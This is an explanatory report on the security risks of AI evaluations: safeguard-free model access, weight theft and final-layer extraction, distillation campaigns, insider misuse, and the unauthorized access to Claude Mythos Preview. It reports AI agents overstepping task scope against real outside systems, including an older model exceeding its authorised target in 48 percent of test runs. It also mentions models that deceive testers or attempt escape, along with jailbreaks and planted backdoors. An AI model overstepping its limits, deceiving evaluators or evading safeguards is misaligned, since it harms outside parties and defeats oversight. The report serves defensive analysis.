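# Security and misuse risks created by AI model evaluations

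## Why evaluators are given models without safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much an AI model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. The developers of the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, run these tests before they release a model and use the results to help decide who may use it and with what protections. Independent organisations and government institutes run their own tests. An evaluator is anyone who runs such tests, including a developer's own staff.

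Ordinary users get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with separate filters that block some of what gets past. Evaluators often work with a version that has some or all of these safeguards removed, because otherwise they cannot find out what the model is able to do. As a result, some of the most hazardous versions of these systems are used for safety testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives a typical example of biological testing. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions, some with images, on which human experts average 0.221. In two longer tasks, it had to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considers notable. Specialists also developed attack scenarios with the model and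 rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Based on these results, Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon, and it keeps filters running on the public version.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber evaluations on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble real ones. It gives an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. An agent is a model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps without a person directing each one. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), one advantage of this format is that a computer can score a run automatically if the tester hides a "flag" in the target system. In July 2026, AISI compared two ranges by running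 seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave the agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

### What a refusal hides

When a model refuses a question, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered. Independent testers had this problem on a large scale in June 2026. Anthropic had released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, was for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 had classifiers, which are separate filters that read a model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. A flagged question got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

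*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how this affected the scores. The testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent and ranked second among all models when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56 percent and ranked 94th. Neither score really measures Fable 5, because the first partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers and the second depends heavily on how often the filter was triggered. Across Vals AI's whole index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. Testers could therefore measure the guarded model well enough in general, but hardly at all in the few subjects that dangerous-capability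 evaluations cover.

The successor model had the same problem. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs on biological tasks, and on one benchmark Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. The refusal rate also depended on the software used to run the model. On a single benchmark, it was 49.3 percent with one program and 16.8 percent with another. Developers also adjust the filters, and an August update cut Fable 5's biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scores measured with the filters on can therefore change a lot even when the underlying model does not.

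An evaluator who mistook those refusals for inability would underestimate what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this a false negative, meaning that the test misses a dangerous capability the model has. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain why this matters even if the public model keeps refusing. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer chooses, can undo refusals. Someone may also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could then run it without the developer's filters.

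DeepLearning.AI fairly objects in its article that a score taken without classifiers describes a version of the model the public can't use. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results both with and without safeguards, because different decisions depend on them. A model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses harmful requests may be suitable to release behind a monitored interface, but not with its weights published.

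*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) shows that models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 percent on a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. The researchers had no models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. That workaround has become less reliable. LatchBio reports that Fable 5.1 refused even some analyses of how human gene variants affect drug response.

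### Taking the safeguards off

Evaluators have several ways round the problem, and each leaves different protections in place.

A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A developer can't always use the model as it was before safety training because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, training may teach helpfulness and refusal together. In that case, someone has to build the helpful-only version specially. Anthropic relied on one for much of its biological testing. Refusals were lowering scores in its expert exercises and its automated tests on known weapons, so several of the published figures come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. The company also thought that some faults, such as guessed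 dose figures and over-optimistic plans, might be worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished one.

Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the model itself. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. A model with its classifiers off may still refuse requests, because the refusals it learnt in training are part of the weights. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta described some cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails" even though the models kept refusing. A thief who copies the weights of a normally trained model has to strip out these learnt refusals, whereas a stolen helpful-only model is ready to use.

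Early checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. A copy from before the end of safety training tends to refuse less. It also exists sooner, which helps outside evaluators who get only a week or so for testing before release. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, though it said that how to define similarity between the proxy and the released model was an open scientific question. It also wanted developers to provide a helpful-only version alongside the release version, safeguards that it could turn on and off, and access to fine-tuning.

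### Who gets access, and how much

Developers do most testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Contractors and invited specialists also take part. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop the long virology tasks, and participants in the human-run biological tests generally used the helpful-only snapshot, along with web search and research tools.

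Independent organisations also evaluate models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, names three of them. METR measures how much substantial work an AI can carry out, Apollo Research looks for models covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Such evaluators typically use an API, which lets them send prompts to a model and receive replies while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Governments have their own institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with developers, and AISI, as a trusted partner, can disable the developers' filters. AISI also examined Mythos 5, which Vals AI and other commercial testers could not do because Anthropic had not released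 the model publicly.

Charnock and colleagues found no common terms for how much access evaluators receive, and proposed three levels. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | What the evaluator can see and change | What the developer discloses | One thing the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Sends prompts, reads the outputs and the model's written reasoning, uses helpful-only versions and checkpoints, turns classifiers on or off | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the safeguards in place, brief statements about internal results | Put the same question to the helpful-only and release versions, to tell refusal from inability |
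| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tunes the model on any data, changes how it selects its words, sees the probabilities behind each choice and the classifiers' responses | Also the settings in use when the model runs, and detailed methods of the internal evaluations | Fine-tune the model on harmful material, to see what ability emerges |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also reads and alters the model's internal states, trains it towards a custom objective, inspects the classifiers directly | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | Examine internal states for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming |

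The lowest level, AL1, is called "black-box" because the evaluator sees nothing of the model's internals, but it includes the helpful-only version and the ability to switch off the classifiers. These give a person seeking dangerous help most of what they would want. The higher levels mainly add opportunities to reverse-engineer the model or learn exactly how its safeguards work, which is why Hurel and colleagues rate the risks separately for each type of access. Their use of the three labels differs slightly from the original. They place the model's raw reasoning at AL2 and count full access to the weights as part of AL3, whereas Charnock and colleagues stress that even white-box work can go through an API or take place on the developer's premises.

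External evaluators have received less access than the scheme calls for. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and more for AL3. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer has not released.

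### Where the harm comes from

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three sources of harm. In adversarial exploitation, a state-backed group, criminal, competitor or insider uses evaluation access to steal, manipulate or weaponise the model. Unintentional compromise is an accidental security or operational failure, which others may later exploit. In model misbehaviour, the model acts against its developer's intentions because of its training or architecture, rather than outside interference.

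The RUSI report focuses on exploitation and accidents, and on the human role in both. This is understandable, since its workshops ended in December 2025. Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, also discuss leaks and misuse by people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed tests in which agents had acted against real outside systems. Misbehaviour by the model was plainly part of the problem, although AISI had also misconfigured some of its task prompts, which led its agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it oversteps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The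 gap suggests that developers can reduce the problem, at least under the conditions of that test.

The conditions that make a test informative also make it dangerous. Evaluators can use a helpful-only model to find out what capabilities the weights contain, but a dishonest evaluator could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants help with a cyberattack. Internet access makes a cyber exercise realistic, but it also means the agent could harm real people. AISI judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not reassess it quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Other evaluators could easily make the same mistake, because tests without safeguards become both more useful and more dangerous as models improve.

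*Improving the safety of AI evals*, a 2023 forum post by Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon, argued before the incidents that evaluations carry neglected risks. Most of the six risks it listed have little to do with security. For instance, a model might learn to deceive its testers, or a passed test might make people careless. The last risk is closer to what happened, since it involves evaluators prompting a capable, misaligned model to attempt an escape as a test, which could lead to a real escape. The post recommended learning as much as possible from cooperative models first, and testing a model's alignment before its capabilities. The AISI case does not fit that advice well, because nobody had prompted the agent to be hostile. The institute had set a puzzle for models that already had alignment training, and had not thought it necessary to tell them to avoid manipulating people.

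## How a model can be stolen or copied through evaluation access

A developer that lets outsiders test a model risks having it copied in three ways. Someone could copy the weights, train another model on the outputs to get a partial copy, or learn how the developer trained the model and use that knowledge to build a similar one. A control that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

Hurel and colleagues use "model theft" for obtaining either the weights or a partial copy of the model, and "capability reconstruction" for obtaining the know-how. They rated how much each kind of access would help a thief. The ratings are only indicative because developers disclose few incidents.

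| Loss | Access it takes | Rated risk from that access | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Reading the model's internals (the full weights only at AL3) | High | States, competitors |
| Partial copy made from outputs | Sending prompts and reading replies (AL1), ideally with token probabilities too (AL2) | Medium | States, competitors |
| Know-how | Seeing training data and methods (partly at AL2, fully at AL3) | High | States, competitors, criminal groups, insiders |

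The last column seems slightly wrong. Know-how is of little use to a criminal group that can't afford to train a frontier model, but stolen weights are ready to run. A model that takes up 1 TB needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, which a well-funded group could rent.

### Copying the weights

Take a model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights) at one byte each. The file is 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 1 Gbit/s, it leaves the building in

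$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{hours}.$$

Now take an evaluator who has only an API and receives 10 million tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word, about 4 bytes of text, so this evaluator receives 40 MB a day. The same volume would take

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bytes per day}} = 25{,}000\ \text{days} \approx 68\ \text{years}.$$

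A model's replies don't contain its parameters, so an evaluator who collected about 40 MB of text a day would have a terabyte after 68 years but still no weights. Because evaluators need so little data, the developer could limit how much leaves its servers without getting in their way. A limit of 1 GB a day would allow the evaluator 25 times what they need, but a thief would take almost three years to copy out a terabyte of weights.

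To steal a model's weights, an attacker has to reach the file that contains them. They could do this with deep read access, with stolen credentials or by breaking into the servers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation have documented dozens of ways to attack weights. Some of the routes that Hurel and colleagues list are still theoretical in the context of evaluations, such as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the behaviour of the machines running the model. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell hypothetical threats from those that research or real incidents have substantiated.

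In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to external researchers it had approved. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at two bytes each, which would take about 17 minutes to transfer over a 1 Gbit/s link. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and weak protections. That fits Meta's part in it, but whoever uploaded the files presumably did so deliberately.

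LLaMA shows what can happen when a developer sends out a model's files, but even white-box evaluation doesn't require that. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model without copying its parameters. The evaluator therefore has no copy of the model to leak, but Tlaie and Farrell still count model theft among the risks of remote evaluation, because an attacker may get into the systems that connect the evaluator to the model.

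### What token probabilities give away

The 68-year figure assumes that the evaluator sees only text, but some evaluators also see the model's probabilities. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. An evaluator who sees the probabilities learns how likely every token was, not just which one the model picked.

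The full list of probabilities for each token contains far more data than the text alone. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly GPT-4's, each token of text carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the full list has 100,000 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the evaluator in the example would receive 4 TB a day, four times the size of the model.

Most of those numbers are redundant, and the redundancy is itself revealing. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited it to extract one layer of working commercial models. The last step of a language model is

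$$f(p) = \operatorname{softmax}(W\,g(p)).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, and $g(p)$ is the list of $h$ numbers that the model computes from it before the final layer. That layer, the matrix $W$, turns the $h$ numbers into one score per token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. LLaMA's smallest version, for example, has 32,000 tokens and an $h$ of 4,096, so its lists of 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Once an observer has seen enough lists, every new one is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the number of lists this takes reveals $h$, the width of the model. The lists also determine $W$ itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

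Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found the width of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo for about $200 and estimated that extracting its full final layer would cost around $2,000. They didn't extract that layer, to protect the model's security. OpenAI had approved the work in advance and confirmed the results.

Customers could both see probabilities and adjust the scores of chosen tokens, and this combination made the attack about ten times cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. The team also found slower methods that needed only the ability to adjust scores, so hiding the probabilities would not have been enough to stop the attack.

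The extraction was real, but the researchers had permission and obtained only a small part of the model. In the smallest LLaMA, for example, the final layer has about 131 million parameters, or 2 percent of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past that layer and no immediate practical use for it. They left open whether such attacks add much to the threat that distillation already poses. This matters for evaluations mainly because grey-box access includes token probabilities, so it may restore access that developers have since restricted for ordinary customers.

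### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, keeps the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The copier can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. None of this requires the weights, so the slowness of text output, which protects the weights, does little to prevent distillation. Token probabilities help here too, because they show how likely each alternative token was, but text is enough.

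Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. In an open letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

The best-known accusation concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said the company might have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI was alleging abuse of its API, not a break-in. A year later, OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to a US congressional committee. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and was using new methods to get round OpenAI's defences.

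Google then reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies that together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, was in the middle of its campaign when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign by people linked to Alibaba.

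By comparison, the evaluator in the example gets 10,000 replies a day if each reply is 1,000 tokens long.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Time the example evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 15 days |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 11 months |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 3.6 years |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 7.9 years |

The reply length is a guess, and replies to coding agents can be much longer. Still, an evaluator would need 68 years to receive as much data as the weights contain, but could match the smallest of these campaigns in about two weeks.

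It is less clear how good the resulting copies are. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). But he also said that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). The US government believes that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. SCSP, an American policy organisation, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP warns that such scores can't separate the effect of distillation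 from the Chinese companies' own engineering. It adds that the exchange counts are the developers' allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their list of the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. This is probably a mistake about dates or versions, and it doesn't undermine the general picture, which several developers report separately. But it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what.

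Developers have got better at stopping this. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Even with a cut that large, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect between 288,000 and 2.9 million exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

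### Did any of it come through evaluators?

The public accusations don't involve evaluators. NSA, CISA and FBI list the routes as APIs, cloud providers, resellers, shared subscriptions and "transfer stations" (proxies that hide where a request comes from). The closest link to evaluation is Anthropic's remark that fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research programmes and startups. A security research programme is open to many more people than a pre-deployment evaluation, and its members don't necessarily get a model without safeguards. But the fraudsters were posing as the kind of people who test models, and Anthropic tightened its checks in response.

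Established evaluators would be taking a big risk by distilling a model on purpose. There are few of them, the developer knows who they are, and getting caught would probably end their business. It seems more likely that someone would steal an evaluator's credentials or records.

Outputs copied through evaluation access could be more valuable per token than anything a paying customer sees. They could include a helpful-only model's answers about weapons and hacking, along with its full written reasoning. Distillers evidently want that reasoning, since Anthropic caught both DeepSeek and Moonshot trying to get Claude to reconstruct its own. Some capabilities can also be copied despite the public filters. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

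Stored records are a particular weakness, because a thief who copies them doesn't have to send the model a single prompt. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, makes a similar point about companies that buy other people's conversations with a model, a practice he considers harder to stop than direct attacks. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts should strictly forbid "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. Such logging is difficult to define, because evaluators have to keep the model's answers to check their results, and a distiller would train on those same answers.

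Defences against distillation could also spoil evaluations. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for a huge volume of traffic in a few areas, very repetitive prompts and a focus on one narrow capability. An automated test of a model's hacking ability looks much like that. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. If a developer's system did this to an evaluator by mistake, the evaluator would underestimate the model and might never find out. Exempting evaluators' accounts from these defences would avoid the problem but make the accounts more attractive to steal.

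Average use per account doesn't help much in telling copying from evaluation. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, spread over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day. Plenty of ordinary users send that many. An evaluator collecting 10,000 replies a day through one account would stand out far more.

### Learning how the developer did it

Know-how includes training methods, the systems that prepare training data, and the techniques developers use to shape a model's behaviour. An evaluator learns little of this by asking the model questions, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk from queries as low. They rate the risk from evaluation results as medium, because results reveal what the model can do and where the developer is heading. They rate the risk as high for training data and methods, which evaluators see mainly at the deepest level of access.

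Limits on data volume would not stop someone from stealing a written description of how a developer trained its model. A 100-page description is perhaps 300 KB of plain text, less than 1 percent of what the example evaluator receives in a day. Someone could also read it and remember the important parts.

Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google engineer whom the US Department of Justice charged in 2025 with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that he had taken information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Public details don't establish whether anyone used the material to replicate a model. An engineer inside a company can see far more of this information than a visiting evaluator can, so the case is better evidence that competitors want such information than that evaluations leak it.

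## Misuse by insiders, contractors and people with stolen access

Someone with access to a model can misuse it without copying it. In an evaluation, the people best placed to do so are the evaluator's staff, the developer's employees and contractors working for either. An outsider can get the same access by stealing a login or finding an account that should have been closed.

### Why an insider differs from a malicious customer

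A malicious customer has to get past the safeguards. A jailbreak may fail, and one that works lasts only for the session. Failed attempts also leave flagged prompts under an account that the developer can close. Someone with a helpful-only model and no classifiers faces none of these obstacles. They can ask a question directly, get the model's best answer, and come back another day for help with a step that failed.

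Safeguards don't stop every customer. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that a cybercriminal had used the company's coding tool to develop and sell ransomware. Criminals can also find models without safeguards. WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from 2023, ran on a small open model, and its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware data. A criminal who wants help with phishing emails therefore has little reason to infiltrate an evaluator. Insider access matters mainly for capabilities that only the newest models have, which are the ones dangerous-capability evaluations look for.

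Insiders are also harder to spot. Few customers have a good reason to ask how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can watch for the ones who do. An evaluator may have to ask such questions thousands of times. Take the evaluator from the previous section, who collects 10,000 replies a day, and suppose that an employee slips in 20 prompts of their own. A reviewer who reads 100 of the day's prompts at random will see at least one of the 20 with probability

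$$1-(1-0.002)^{100} \approx 0.18.$$

A reviewer may not notice an insider's own prompt among 99 test prompts, because it looks much like them. Looking for prompts that don't belong to the test would probably work better, such as one that names a real company in an exercise about an invented one, or one typed by hand in a test that normally runs automatically. This doesn't help much if the insider helped design the test, since they could include the questions they wanted answered.

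Evaluators who can fine-tune a model can do more damage. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of "weaponisation", meaning use of the model to cause real-world harm, as medium for someone who can only send prompts and high for someone who can change the model's internals. Someone with that access could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave later. Unlike a jailbreak, a backdoor affects everyone who uses the altered model. But if the evaluator works on a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards, the backdoor shouldn't reach customers.

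### From vetting to the end of access

A developer has to decide whom to trust before it grants access. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting outside evaluators, screening their personnel and assessing their security. High-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, also check people before letting them in. Vetting can fail if the developer checks the organisation but not the individuals, who may include temporary staff and subcontractors. A person can also pass the check honestly and decide a year later to misuse their access. Bad vetting often becomes apparent only after somebody misbehaves, but one simple early sign is that more people are using the access than the developer approved.

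The evaluator receives credentials, such as passwords, security keys or tokens. A token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it has permission. Hurel and colleagues use the term "credential compromise" for cases where an attacker obtains a third party's credentials, for example through phishing, a break-in or an insider's help, and uses that party's access.

In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data and look for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. An evaluator's token could be just as useful to a thief, because a basic token works for anyone who holds it.

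Use of stolen access may show up as requests from an unfamiliar place, or from two distant places at once. A thief working from inside the evaluator's network would show neither sign. Hurel and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication and hardware security keys, which make it much harder to log in with a stolen password. These measures protect automated tests less, because the tests often run overnight with nobody there to confirm a login.

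Even if nobody steals anything, an evaluator may have more access than the test requires. Someone who needs one model for a week may get an account that also reaches other models, or that can fine-tune when the test only needs prompts. The remedy, which security specialists call "least privilege", is to give each account only the access its task requires. If the developer records what the task requires, an automatic check can flag any request for something else. Without that record, nobody can tell from the logs whether an unusual request was allowed.

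Monitoring can fail because nobody keeps logs or because nobody reads them. It is hard to decide who should read them. The evaluator knows best which prompts belong to the test, but an insider misusing the access may be one of the people checking the logs. The developer is more independent, but the evaluator may not want to show it every question, because the developer could train its next model to pass the test. If monitoring fails completely, the developer may hear about the misuse from a victim or a journalist.

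Finally, someone has to remove access when the authorised period ends. Hurel and colleagues use the term "access persistence" for access that stays active after that period and that adversaries then exploit. A contract may end while the account stays open, or a tester may leave the company with a working token still in a script on their laptop. Activity on an account after its end date is an obvious sign, but people may not check for it.

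Credentials that expire automatically prevent most cases of access being left active after it is needed, because nobody has to remember to switch them off. But they can also cut off an honest evaluator whose test is delayed. Losing a day matters when outside testers get less than a week with a model, so a developer may be tempted to set the expiry date far too late.

Hurel and colleagues rate both risks for each type of access:

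| What the access covers | Risk from stolen credentials | Risk from access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High |
| System settings | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Medium | Not rated |
| Evaluation data and results | Medium | Not rated |
| Connected tools and systems | Not rated | High |
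| The servers that run the model | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues don't rate stolen credentials in the row on connected tools, which is odd because elsewhere they list login tokens as part of that access. They also don't rate leftover access to training data, which makes more sense. Someone who can read the data may need only one visit to copy it, whereas someone who can change a model gains from being able to return.

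Evidence about leftover access is limited. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risk with a Business Insider story about an Anthropic contractor that had left a folder open to anyone on the internet. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. It was exposed by accident, not through access that someone kept after their permission ended, and there is no evidence that anyone misused it.

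### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model could attack computer systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

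Anthropic gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other organisations, and around 40 more got access.

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased AI models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration.

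To get in, the group seems to have needed both some existing access and the model's web address. The access came from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named the addresses of other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the information used for the guess came from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI.

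Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. The other details, including the Discord group, the contractor, the guessed address and the start date, come from Bloomberg's reporting. Other news outlets repeated the story, which is not independent confirmation. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access in April, but it doesn't show when that access began.

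It is also unclear how much the group could access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, raises the possibility that the breach exposed other Anthropic models. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule this out, because the vendor's environment may have given access to several models. When Jungco wrote *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, the investigation was still open and the vendor's name was not public. A published outcome of the investigation is hard to find.

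If Bloomberg's account is right, guessing the model's address should not have been enough to gain access. An address specifies where to send a request, and a separate check should decide whether the sender may use that model. Either the contractor's account had permission to use Mythos Preview, which it may not have needed, or the system didn't check permissions. The Next Web describes the incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. That seems fair, but it isn't public which company was responsible for checking permissions.

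The detection failure looks at least as serious. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez it still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it may have learnt of the problem from Bloomberg. If Anthropic had known earlier, it would be hard to explain why the group still had access.

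The group reportedly said it was motivated by curiosity, and Bloomberg found that it hadn't been using the model for cyberattacks. This was lucky, because a criminal who knew the same contractor could have used the reported method to get access.

Project Glasswing gave partners restricted access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure software, not evaluate the model. But a developer that sends a dangerous model to outside evaluators relies on much the same arrangement. The public can't use the model, while people at other organisations can, and those organisations' security partly determines who else gets access. AI companies also commonly hire contractors to test models, according to an Australian Financial Review passage quoted by Jungco. It is unclear whether the vendor in this case was hired for that purpose.

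An evaluation does usually involve fewer people. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the partner companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". A rough calculation supports him. If each of $n$ people has an independent probability $p$ of leaking access or losing their credentials in a year, the probability of at least one failure is

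$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it or having it stolen, an evaluation team of 20 has a 2 percent chance of at least one such failure, and a group of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that each person's risk is independent, which isn't true of people who share an employer, because one break-in can expose all their accounts. Still, the difference is large enough that a developer has good reason to count the individuals with access rather than the partner organisations.

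Lindner told Fortune that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have breached the model already. He offered no direct evidence. A state has more resources than a Discord group, but this group had a member with inside access, which may have mattered more.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

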